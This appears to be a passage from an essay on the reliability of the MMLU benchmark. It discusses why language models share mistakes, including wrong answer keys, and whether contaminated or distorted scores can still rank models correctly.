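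Shared training text probably explains some of the overlap, since a mistake that many websites repeat will end up in many models. But models can also agree often for more ordinary reasons. If two strong models miss the same 10% of the test, the answer key might be wrong on a fifth of those items, with both models choosing the right answer. On the rest, one of the three wrong options might be obviously silly, so that the models' mistakes are split evenly between the other two. The models would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 60% of the items they miss. Wrong keys would also help explain why better models agree more, because these items make up a larger share of what a better model misses.

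One such item on the data page is a constitutional law question about a state that requires new candidates to collect five times as many signatures as experienced ones. None of the 71 models chose D, the answer marked correct, and five of the six models whose answers are displayed chose B. Either the models share a misconception about election law or the answer key is wrong.

Shared mistakes suggest that models have learned from similar sources and have similar gaps. Medical students who used the same textbook would also have similar gaps, so this isn't evidence of shallow pattern matching. Shared mistakes are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models have memorised the answer key, because a model that had would be marked correct even where the key is wrong.

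### Valid rankings from unreliable scores

A score could be a poor measure of how much a model knows and still rank models correctly. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, holds a similar view. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he thinks they are broken but fixable.

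Distorted scores still rank models correctly if the distortions affect every model equally. Suppose two models would score 85% and 88% without any help from memorization. If memorization adds 3 points to each, both scores are too high but the order is right. If it adds 5 points to the first and none to the second, the weaker model ranks higher, with 90% against 88%.

Much of the evidence on MMLU fits Hardt's view. Models kept their order when Myrzakhan and colleagues removed the answer options and when Balepur and colleagues left out contaminated items. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that when two models' scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, predictions from other results ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

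In 2023, however, a change of scoring method reversed the ranking of Falcon-40B and LLaMA-65B. Rankings can also change when some models have had more practice with exam questions than others, and Hardt, with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. That wouldn't help much with today's leading models, whose MMLU scores are nearly tied.

Even if MMLU ranks models correctly, it might not be ranking them by knowledge. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge benchmarks often agreed with reasoning benchmarks as well as they agreed with each other. A higher MMLU score may reflect more knowledge, better reasoning, or both. Ranking first also doesn't show that a model has much knowledge, since one model would rank first even if all of them were skilled guessers.
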